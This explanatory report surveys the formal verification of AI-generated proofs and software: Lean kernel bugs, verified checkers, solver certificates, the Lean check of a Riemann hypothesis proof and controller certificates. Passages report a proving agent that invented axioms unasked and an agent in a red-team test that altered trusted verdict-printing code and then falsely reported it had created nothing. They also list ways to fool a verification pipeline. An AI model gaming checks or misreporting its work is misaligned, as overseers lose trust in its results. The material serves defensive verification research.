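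Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the kernel bug, because Lean's front end, which translates source code for the kernel, catches the malformed expression. To trigger it, a file had to contain a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that Comparator by itself offered no protection, because the bad proof survived export. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug because its code for these definitions was ported from the official kernel. The latest version of nanoda would have caught the false proof.

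The two checkers' bugs were independent, as the one-in-a-trillion calculation requires, but one file still got past both. The calculation also assumes that nobody is choosing candidates to exploit those bugs.

### The summer's bug hunt

Another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had come to light a few days earlier, and the developers fixed it in a special release on July 22. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that to exploit it, an attacker needed to run a program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator was not vulnerable to the bug.

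After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean team search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The search found more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists 12 changes to the kernel and identifies five of them as fixes for soundness bugs. Two of the five bugs could also have made comparator accept an invalid proof if the user had not added a separate kernel such as nanoda. The other seven changes are precautions or fixes for less serious or uncertain problems.

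The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), from August 21, describes further kernel and runtime fixes and urges everyone to upgrade. De Moura published a postmortem of the bug hunt on August 24. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, reports three more soundness issues that AI systems found while trying to break the kernel, and describes additional defensive checks.

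People set out to find these bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. CryptoProver's agent did cheat without being asked, but it invented axioms, which is far easier than breaking a kernel. Ordinary programs now catch invented axioms, so a model under pressure to produce a proof has fewer easy ways to cheat and may start trying to exploit bugs in Lean unasked.

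In a post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard rejects both the conclusion some people have drawn that every paper with Lean code must be correct and the opposite conclusion that soundness bugs and cheating AIs make the Lean check almost worthless. As a small piece of evidence of the check's value, he mentions that a sign error led to the retraction of three papers in OpenAI's October 2026 release, none of which had Lean code.

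### A sham proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The security company Trail of Bits found a flaw outside the kernel while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows how a bug in a text function leads to a "proof" that fits on one screen. The function cuts a slice out of a piece of text, and Lean has two versions of it. One is a logical definition, which the kernel uses. The other is fast compiled code. They disagree when the starting position is astronomically large:

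1. By the logical definition, a one-byte slice at such a position is empty, and Lean can prove this in the ordinary way.
2. The compiled code returns the whole text. With `native_decide`, Lean therefore "proves" that the same slice contains "a truly marvelous proof".
3. The empty text then equals a text that isn't empty. That is a contradiction, so Fermat's Last Theorem follows, as would its negation.

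The editor shows blue check marks beside the result. But in addition to the three standard axioms, the theorem's axiom list has a fourth, which records that the proof relied on native evaluation. Anyone who reads the list can see that the compiler is part of the theorem's trusted base.

The kernel worked correctly, since it accepted a deduction from a false axiom. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report, and resolved the remaining disagreement five days later.

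### Whether so much belongs in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz affair in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He argues that the kernels of systems like Lean and Rocq do too much, and that the proofs these systems store are not worth the memory.

Lean's kernel has built-in rules for nested types of data, and Rocq's has rules for recursive functions with pattern matching. Both have been sources of soundness bugs. Isabelle's kernel starts from a few simple principles, from which its developers derived such types and functions. The derivation was tedious, but a mistake in it cannot produce a contradiction because it lies outside the kernel. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have even better records than Isabelle, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

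Lean's history supports this criticism. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), the developers extended the kernel for speed when they rewrote the rest of the system as Lean 4. They added arithmetic on large numbers, nested types and built-in projections, and these additions introduced some soundness bugs. Both bugs in the Collatz affair involved these features, nested types in Lean's kernel and projections in nanoda. The rewrite also made the older independent checkers unusable, so people had to write new ones.

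Paulson's case against stored proofs is weaker. Isabelle follows Milner's design and doesn't store proofs. The usual argument for storing them is that a separate program can check them again. Paulson replies that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. He compares stored proofs to a spare car towed in case the first breaks down. In July a kernel failed, and the independent check failed too.

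Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura's postmortem gave some evidence for the other side, since nanoda had caught all the mistakes OpenAI's search found in the kernel. Those were test cases rather than errors in published mathematics, but they show that a second checker can catch what the first misses.

De Moura also responds to a proposal to prevent such attacks by restricting the programs that Lean files can run. He calls it misguided because an attacker could bypass the front end by writing Lean's compiled files directly or by modifying memory. The kernel therefore has to reject malformed input without help from any other component, and it should do so in its own process. This requires a proof object that can be moved out of the process that produced it, and de Moura counts this ability among the main advantages of stored proofs.

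Paulson is right that a smaller kernel has fewer places for bugs. But his alternative doesn't store proofs, so a reader who wants to recheck a result that an AI proved has to rerun the code that produced it, which the reader doesn't trust.

### Checkers that come with proofs of their own

Lean's developers responded first by adding checkers. Breitner counts 36 in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection for testing them against each other. Lean itself now includes four kernels besides the official one, and the command `lake check --paranoid` runs a project through all of them. Adding checkers only makes it harder to find an invalid proof that they all accept, whereas proving a checker sound establishes that it accepts no invalid proof.

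Breitner first tried to build a checker that would justify its own steps. He started from nanoda on July 30 and had Claude add a small proof system for set theory. Whenever the checker simplified an expression e to e′, it also had to prove that e and e′ stand for the same set. Anyone could then rely on each verdict without a general proof that the program was correct. The method handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow, because it had to carry long set-theoretic statements around and repeat checks that served only to build the justifications.

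His next checker, con-leche, has one proof that covers every input. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where each type corresponds to a set and each expression of that type to an element of the set. `False` has no elements, so it corresponds to the empty set. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of `False`, because that proof would correspond to an element of the empty set.

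The proof also answers doubts about Lean's logic itself, since it would fail if the rules that con-leche applies were contradictory. But it leaves several things to trust:

- The set theory has to be consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.
- Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so in principle a bug there could have let a faulty proof through.
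- The compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program could contain errors.

Relying on the official kernel is less circular in practice than it looks. The known kernel bugs require a deliberately malformed definition, and a proof about con-leche would contain one only by accident, or if Claude put it there and nobody noticed.

To guard against bugs in the compiler and runtime, Breitner made a second version of con-leche, called con-ron. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust program follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, so the same bug is very unlikely to corrupt both. Checking a proof with both therefore protects against most errors of this kind, but not against a mistake in the algorithm's specification.

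The proof does not slow con-leche down. On all of Mathlib, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds with eight threads. In October, de Moura wrote that he expected Mario Carneiro's project to verify lean4lean, which follows the official kernel's code closely, to finish within a few months.

### Certificates for solvers

Users of Dafny and Verus have to trust the solver Z3. When a solver finds that a formula can be satisfied, it can supply values that anyone can test, but an unsatisfiable result comes with nothing to inspect. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Tobias Philipp (2026) had AI agents extend Z3 to write a certificate for each unsatisfiable result and build verified programs to check these certificates.

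The simplest certificates can be read by hand. Take four conditions on two statements x and y:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No assignment of true or false to x and y satisfies all four conditions, and a certificate shows this in two steps. Step 5 adds the condition "x" and cites conditions 1 and 2. If x were false, condition 1 would force y to be true, and condition 2 would fail. Step 6 cites conditions 5, 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 forces y to be true, and condition 4 fails. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker never has to search, which keeps it small enough to verify.

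A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications. The agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote everything else. For most kinds of certificate they built two checkers, one that Isabelle generates from definitions the agents proved sound, and a faster one in Rust that they verified with Verus. Verifying the Rust checkers this way is circular, because Verus relies on Z3. Philipp therefore collected all 3,726 of Z3's answers from verifying 20 programs, including the three Rust checkers, and ran the certificates through the new checkers. All of them passed. This took roughly 23 minutes on a laptop, about as long as Verus had needed to verify the programs. The other 17 programs were small examples, so the result is weak evidence of how many certificates would pass on other people's code.

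The work also found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including Z3. The solvers had reported that formulas had no solution when the formulas did have one.

Philipp then planted defects in his own system to see which ones it would catch. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary tools around them let through 14 of 17 planted defects in four groups of attacks: editing a protected specification, hiding an unproved assumption, writing a test that tests nothing, and tampering with the code that prints the verdict. After Philipp fixed the tools, none got through on a second run, but the fixes targeted these particular attacks.

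In an early version, someone could swap two calls at the end of the program so that it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Verus still accepted the program because the specification did not cover the printed verdict. Philipp had first instructed agents to attack the system on their own, but their safety guardrails blocked or halted that experiment. Before the halt, one agent changed the trusted code that prints the verdict, then stated in its final report that it had created nothing. So even when a checker is sound, the few lines of code that report its answer also need protection.

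### Proofs too large to recheck easily

De Moura names scale as a major concern. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Tau Ceti over 3 million, and Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over 13 million. A repository for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem alone has more than 50 million, and people in the Lean community have proposed libraries of over a billion.

Checking such a project starts with compiling the source files in Lean, which means running all the tactics and building the complete proofs. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, his own computer quickly ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where it compiled.

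An independent checker needs the proof as an export file, which lists every definition and proof step as text. De Moura writes that this method does not scale to the largest libraries. The text files are bulky, so he wants a compact binary format. He also wants external checkers to work incrementally, so that a small change to a library doesn't require rechecking all of it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

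On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude, and it came as a Lean library of 17 million lines, too long for any referee to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Their statement goes through the four questions that Buzzard had published a week earlier for judging AI-generated Lean code.

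**Is the statement right?** The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for complex numbers s where the sum converges. Mathematicians have extended the function to every complex number except 1. The points where it equals 0, called its zeros, determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. In Mathlib's definition, the hypothesis is that a complex number s has real part 1/2 if `riemannZeta` is 0 at s, s does not equal −2(n + 1) for any n in ℕ, and s ≠ 1.

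The second condition excludes the known zeros. It uses n + 1 because ℕ starts at 0 and the first excluded number is −2. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because Lean gives the function a value at 1, where it is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Alpöge's proof uses this definition, which was already in Mathlib and which experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed. The classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, needed 5,600 lines of new definitions.

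Readers still depend on Mathlib's definition of `riemannZeta`. If a mistake there had produced a function without any zeros, the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how that statement came out of a larger project on the zeta function and the related Dirichlet L-functions. They also proved Dirichlet's theorem that certain sequences, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …, contain infinitely many primes. A badly wrong definition would probably have interfered with that proof.

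Dozens of people compiled the library's 175,187 modules without errors, and all obtained the same export file. Andrew Sutherland kept a public log of the checks on an MIT page, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition in them.

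A theorem called `riemannHypothesis` could prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis, for instance if the library had its own definition under the same name. The community therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib and compared it with Alpöge's theorem. Two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that they match. Sutherland's version of the test covered five theorems, including the analogous hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions. The comparison covered 51,692 definitions and other declarations, because two statements can look identical and still differ in something they depend on.

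Sutherland's audit found that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The library uses Lean 4.33.1, which still has the bug that Trail of Bits exploited, but a proof that used native evaluation would have shown an extra axiom. The checkers then worked on the export file, which is inert data, so hostile code in the Lean source could not reach them.

| Checker | Written in | Is the checker itself verified? | Result on the Riemann proof |
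|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | no | accepted |
| nanoda | Rust | no | accepted in 28 minutes with 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | in progress | accepted, module by module |
| con-leche | Lean | yes | accepted in 3 minutes with 64 threads |
| con-ron | Rust | yes, by its link to con-leche | accepted |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition it contains. They reported the definition as unsupported rather than reporting an error in the proof, and a newer con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed after Sutherland raised it. The official kernel, which runs on a single thread, was still working on the export file when he last updated the page that evening, but the community's statement the next day lists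 it among the checkers that accepted the proof.

The export file is 61.6 GB, and a full check with comparator needs about 100 GB of memory. If file size grows in proportion to line count, the Courtade–Kumar repository would produce a file of about 180 GB, and a billion-line library one of about 3.6 TB. Processor time is a smaller problem, since con-leche used at most about 3.5 hours and nanoda at most about 37, spread over many threads. Anyone can download the file and repeat the check on a rented server.

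Claude had a part in almost every stage. It found the proof with Alpöge and wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. The official kernel and nanoda, which predate con-leche and do not rely on its proof, accepted the same file, so the verdict does not depend only on a checker that Claude wrote.

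## Tasks outside mathematics and software

Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is entirely mathematical. A claim about a drone or a power grid also depends on physical behavior that is known only approximately. Control engineers therefore prove theorems about a mathematical model of the system, and neural networks now propose some of the certificates used in these proofs.

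### Certificates for controllers

A controller is a program that reads a machine's state, such as a drone's tilt and speed, and chooses the next action many times a second. Engineers want to know from which starting states the controller will bring the machine to a target, such as hovering level. Simulations can try only some of the infinitely many starting states.

In the 1890s the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to cover every starting point without calculating any paths. His method uses a quantity V, now called a Lyapunov function, that behaves like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. V is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If this holds throughout a region that the machine can't leave, the machine approaches the target from every point in the region. V serves as a certificate, and checking it only requires comparing its values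 before and after one step from each point.

Take a device whose distance from its target is x. Left alone, it drifts away, and a controller adds a push u to bring it back:

next x = x + x³ + u.

Suppose a network first proposes u = −0.5x and V = x². A solver checks whether V falls for every x from −1 to 1, except at the target itself, and returns the counterexample x = 0.9. The next position is 0.9 + 0.729 − 0.45 = 1.179, so V rises from 0.81 to 1.39. The counterexample goes into the training data, and the network next proposes u = −1.2x, which gives

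next x = x · (x² − 0.2).

When x is between −1 and 1, x² is between 0 and 1, so the factor in brackets is between −0.2 and 0.8. Each step therefore reduces the distance by at least a fifth and V by at least 36%, from any starting point in the region. The table shows the device's path from x = 0.9 under both controllers.

| Step | x with u = −0.5x | x with u = −1.2x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
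| 1 | 1.179 | 0.549 |
| 2 | 2.228 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 12.18 | −0.011 |

When several numbers describe the state, V can fall while the machine leaves the region that the solver has checked. Engineers therefore find the smallest value of V among the outside states that the machine could reach in one step from inside the region. If that value is 5, a machine that starts inside with V below 5 can never leave, because V only falls. The guarantee applies to those starting states, which usually make up only part of the checked region.

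### What solvers can check

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained controllers to balance a pendulum upright and to keep a vehicle on a circular path. Each system's state consists of two numbers. The controllers are networks with 177 parameters, and the neural Lyapunov functions have about 320 to 340.

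To check a pair, the method divides the region into cells, and a solver finds the largest possible change in V within each cell. If the largest change is negative, V falls everywhere in the cell. The solver represents the networks exactly, neuron by neuron, but replaces the equations of motion with simpler upper and lower bounds. Because of these bounds, it can reject a cell where V does fall everywhere, but it will not accept one where V does not. Training and checking together took between one and six minutes on average, depending on the system and the type of Lyapunov function.

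The experiments also included a plain quadratic formula for V, similar to x² in the example, with a neural controller. As with auxiliary points in geometry, a network was not always the best proposer. On the pendulum, the best type of neural Lyapunov function certified an average area 2.5 times as large as the formula did, but on the vehicle, the formula's area was 2.3 times as large as the best network's.

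Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, certified a controller for a larger system, a four-rotor drone whose state takes ten numbers to describe. They certify that any two paths of the controlled drone draw closer together, rather than using a Lyapunov function. Training the controller and certifying a region took less than ten minutes, excluding compilation. Their method checks 2ⁿ corner cases for a state of n numbers, which is 1,024 for this drone but over a million for a system with 20.

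Checkers have also become faster. For systems that change continuously rather than in steps, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports a verifier 40 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal, an older general-purpose solver. But a checker can still run out of time. In *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026), verification took two minutes to an hour on a laptop for three cases. In two of them, the verified threshold (like the 5 above) reached 84% and 90% of the highest value that sampling had not ruled out. For a quadrotor it reached only about a tenth, and checking the next level exceeded the computing budget.

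These guarantees are weaker than a Lean proof in two ways. First, V barely changes close to the target, which makes numerical checks unreliable, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small area there. Their certificate can show that the pendulum gets close to upright and stays close, but not that it settles exactly. Second, the result relies on a large commercial solver, which does not produce a proof that a small kernel can recheck. *LLM2Cert* (2026) applies the methods of the earlier sections to control by having a language model propose certificates for a solver or Lean to check.

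Even a perfect check would apply only to the model of the machine. The pendulum model, for example, has a mass of 0.15 kg, an arm half a metre long, and no wind. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* simplifies the physics further by replacing a quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, which gives the verifiers fewer kinds of function to handle. A certificate then applies to that network, and someone still has to show that real drones behave the same way.

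### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the same approach for AI systems in general. A guaranteed safe system needs three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's environment behaves and responds to it;
- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

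In the example above, the world model is the equation for the next x, the specification is that the device approaches 0 from anywhere between −1 and 1, and the verifier is the solver. The guarantee can be a certainty or a limit on the probability of harm. The proposal also allows several world models at once, for cases where nobody knows which is right.

The main attempt to do this is Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple started at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original plan to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials.

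### Modelling the world

A proof about a physical or social system starts from a model of that system, and may be worthless if the model is wrong. The equation of a pendulum fits on one line, but nobody can write down how a new drug will affect every patient or how millions of people will react to a rumour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research directions, but acknowledges that such models remain hard to construct.

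Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the world model has to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, and that where possible it should be cautious and include more than can really happen. Suppose the device in the example stands in a draught that can move it by up to 0.1 at each step, in either direction. The modeller needs only a bound on the draught, not a prediction of it. From any x between −1 and 1, the next distance is at most 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the device stays in the region. Repeating this kind of calculation shows that after four steps the device is within 0.14 of the target and remains there. The guarantee is weaker than before, since the device no longer settles at 0, but it holds for every sequence of draughts up to that strength.

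But a model can allow for so much disturbance that it can no longer guarantee anything. If the draught can move the device by 0.3, one gust can take it from 1 to 1.1. The controller's rule then moves it to 1.111 and 1.149, and the device drifts away even in still air. So this approach works for machines whose disturbances engineers can measure and limit. For a drug or a rumour, nobody knows what limit would be large enough to be safe and small enough to allow a proof.

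### Stating the harm

A specification must also define harm mathematically. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to the system doing nothing. For a power grid, the specification could require that the AI's decisions raise the yearly risk of a blackout by no more than some small amount.

This protects people only against harms that somebody has listed. A grid controller that prevents large blackouts by always cutting off the same small town first could meet the requirement. The specification for the sorting method that returned an empty list had a similar gap, but one extra line fixed it. Here people would have to agree on what counts as fair, and they may keep finding new cases.

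Like Kleppmann, Ammann expects the specifications to need the most attention once AI can find the proofs. The plan includes tools that search for edge cases and hidden assumptions, and methods for the affected people to deliberate over which risks are acceptable, though it presents both as open research problems. Such tools and methods would make mistakes easier to find, but they couldn't show that a list of harms is complete.

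### Conditions outside the model

A model that was adequate when people approved it may become inadequate because parts wear out, the weather changes, or someone attacks the system. The certificate is still mathematically valid, but its assumptions no longer hold.

Ammann proposes to keep checking after deployment, using a run-time monitor that compares sensor readings with what the world model allows. If the modellers assumed draughts of at most 0.1, the device should never move from 1 to 1.1, so the monitor raises an alarm when it does, and a backup controller takes over. With a stronger push of u = −1.5x, for example, the backup would return the device to 0.78 at the next step. The plan is to certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup together.

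A monitor helps most when a safe fallback exists, such as stopping a factory robot. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its backup needs a guarantee for conditions the main model left out. The monitor also can't detect anything the sensors don't measure.

### From gatekeepers to firewalls

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand, which would have trained specialised AI to use the programme's tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the needed abilities anyway. The programme redirected the strand's £18 million to open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

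Its first application is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, an American military research programme, provides a precedent. Its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Work closer to the original vision is at an earlier stage. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, for example, one funded team is researching how to use AI safely in pharmaceutical supply chains.

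The strongest demonstrations of 2025 and 2026 come from small control systems and from software, such as the machine-code proofs for Signal's protocol. Software is an easier case than a patient or an economy because the world model describes a processor, which engineers designed to follow a written specification. Ammann proposes checking climate and epidemiological models for consistency rather than correctness.

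### Tasks that have no checker

Other tasks are hard to certify even with a good model of the world, because no one can state the goal exactly. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of a physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket. The physicist could write that method as a program that can be verified, but could not write down how they recognise their mother's face.

If someone asks an AI whether to leave a secure job to start a business, good advice depends on how much risk the person can bear, on facts that neither of them knows, and on what the person will care about in ten years. Even afterward, nobody will know how the other choice would have turned out. A checker could confirm the loan calculation or look up a cited law, but these are only parts of the advice, and the recommendation could be foolish even if both are correct.

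A researcher can test whether a text persuades people by asking for their opinions before and after they read it, but this doesn't show whether they had good reason to change their minds. A system trained on this measure would learn misleading arguments as readily as sound ones, provided they persuaded people.

Research judgment is the ability to choose a good question and recognise a promising result. The results may be checkable, sometimes years later, but the choice isn't checkable when the researcher makes it. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier study in which reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out the ideas, the model's advantage in novelty disappeared, and reviewers gave higher ratings to the finished projects based on researchers' ideas.

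### Whether AI lags on open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One reason for such a gap is that developers can use a checker to train models, as AlphaProof's developers did, but have no equally reliable signal for advice or research taste.

Their main evidence is an experiment from their own project, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The unpublished papers' authors graded the two papers the agents produced and clearly rejected both.

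METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found something similar with different tasks. It is known for estimating the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR updated its evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI capabilities, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

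Performance inside AI companies also falls short of what benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, as extrapolated from METR's benchmark, with company data on real research tasks. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. This supports the idea of a gap, but real work is messier than a benchmark, and the comparison doesn't separate tasks that lack a checker from those that are just untidy.

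Other evidence suggests that the lag may not last or matter as much. METR examined AI research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If poor judgment were holding AI back badly, one might expect a smaller effect. However, much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, so models could speed it up while people still choose the questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR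 found most informative, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

The experiment on the two unpublished papers is also small, and its agent was built on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced. Narayanan accepted in a September post that models might soon overcome the limits in creativity and judgment found in the experiment. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also shows that a verifiable task can demand great originality, since Lean checked only the finished proof and a person or model had to choose the ideas that led to it. Training on such problems may improve judgment elsewhere, though METR's results suggest that not enough of the improvement has carried over yet.

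A model with better judgment would still not produce a certificate. It might come to give better career advice than any human counsellor, and people would have good reason to use it, but their confidence would rest on its record or on an understanding of the model itself. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, leaving them the work that is hard to formalize. Some of that work can be formalized when somebody finds an exact statement for part of a vague goal, as Anthropic and Theorem did for software security with their no-crash theorems, but nobody has found a comparable statement for good advice.

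## What verification costs and whether it competes

Even where a checker exists, developers don't have to use it. They can let a network write its proof in ordinary English, or its program without a proof, and then trust the result or have people review it. The premise that networks find certificates often and cheaply enough therefore has to hold up against this alternative. A system that produces certificates is competitive if it comes close to the best unchecked system on four measures, on the same tasks:

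- The success rate is the share of attempted tasks that it solves correctly.
- The cost is the computing and human work per solved task, including failed attempts and the writing of formal statements.
- The delay is the time between receiving a task and having an answer that people can use.
- The coverage is the share of the tasks people care about that the system can attempt at all.

A system can do very well on some of these and badly on another. For example, AlphaGeometry 2 solved a 2024 olympiad problem within 19 seconds, but it can't express an inequality.

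### Lean and English at the olympiad

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' limit of four and a half hours per session. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Kung and colleagues note that Harmonic's Aristotle reached the gold-medal score on the same problems with proofs in Lean. ByteDance's systems, which also used Lean, solved four problems by the deadline and a fifth afterwards.

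The success rates were almost the same, so the two kinds of system differed mainly in delay and human work. People had to grade the English-language systems' proofs line by line. ByteDance's Lean proofs needed no human grading, but people first had to translate the problems into Lean.

Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, told Scientific American that the company worked in English because it wanted general-purpose methods that would also work outside mathematics. A method that depends on Lean can't be used for tasks that Lean can't express.

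Systems that use Lean have since become faster. On the December 2025 Putnam contest, Kung and colleagues report a total running time of 822 minutes for LEAP's solutions to all 12 problems, compared with 2,682 minutes for Axiom's system and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent. LEAP's slowest problem took 122 minutes, so solving all 12 in parallel would have taken about two hours, while contestants get six.

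The 60 harder olympiad-style problems in LEAP's main test allow a more detailed comparison because Google researchers had already used them to test English proofs, which people graded.

| System | Language of the proofs | 30 basic problems | 30 advanced problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | English | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 attempts | Lean | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| LEAP with Gemini 3.1 Pro, two runs | Lean | 83.3% | 56.7% |

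The comparison in the table favours LEAP because it used a newer model and worked on each problem for much longer than a single attempt takes. A stronger English-language system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, scored 65.7% on the advanced problems in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), above LEAP's 56.7%. The human graders also gave partial credit, which Lean does not do.

LEAP solved all 14 advanced problems in algebra and number theory, but only three of the 16 in combinatorics and geometry. By mid-2026, then, a Lean-based system could match any system that wrote its proofs in English on algebra and number theory, but requiring a Lean proof still meant losing most of the solutions in combinatorics and geometry.

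### When another network does the grading

A laboratory that produces thousands of English proofs can't have people read them all, so it often uses a second network to grade them. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* describes Google's automatic grader, whose scores had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human experts across 170 internal systems, where 1 would be perfect. This is good enough to tell a strong system from a weak one. For individual proofs, the Google team recommends using the grader alongside human checking.

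In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad to find out what graders miss. Each error was meant to lower the score by a particular number of points out of seven. Two experts marked the 48 resulting solutions, and their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the experts that well. The experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time, but they were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

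The team had a model argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7, judge how fair each argument was, and examine the most plausible marks in further rounds. This raised agreement with the experts by 26% over the best earlier grader.

A grader can also decline to answer when it isn't sure. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a system that rewrites a solution as small steps, has a network judge each one, and returns the answer only if every step passes. They ran it with small open models on 100 graduate-level science questions. The table shows the average result per 100 attempts.

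| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
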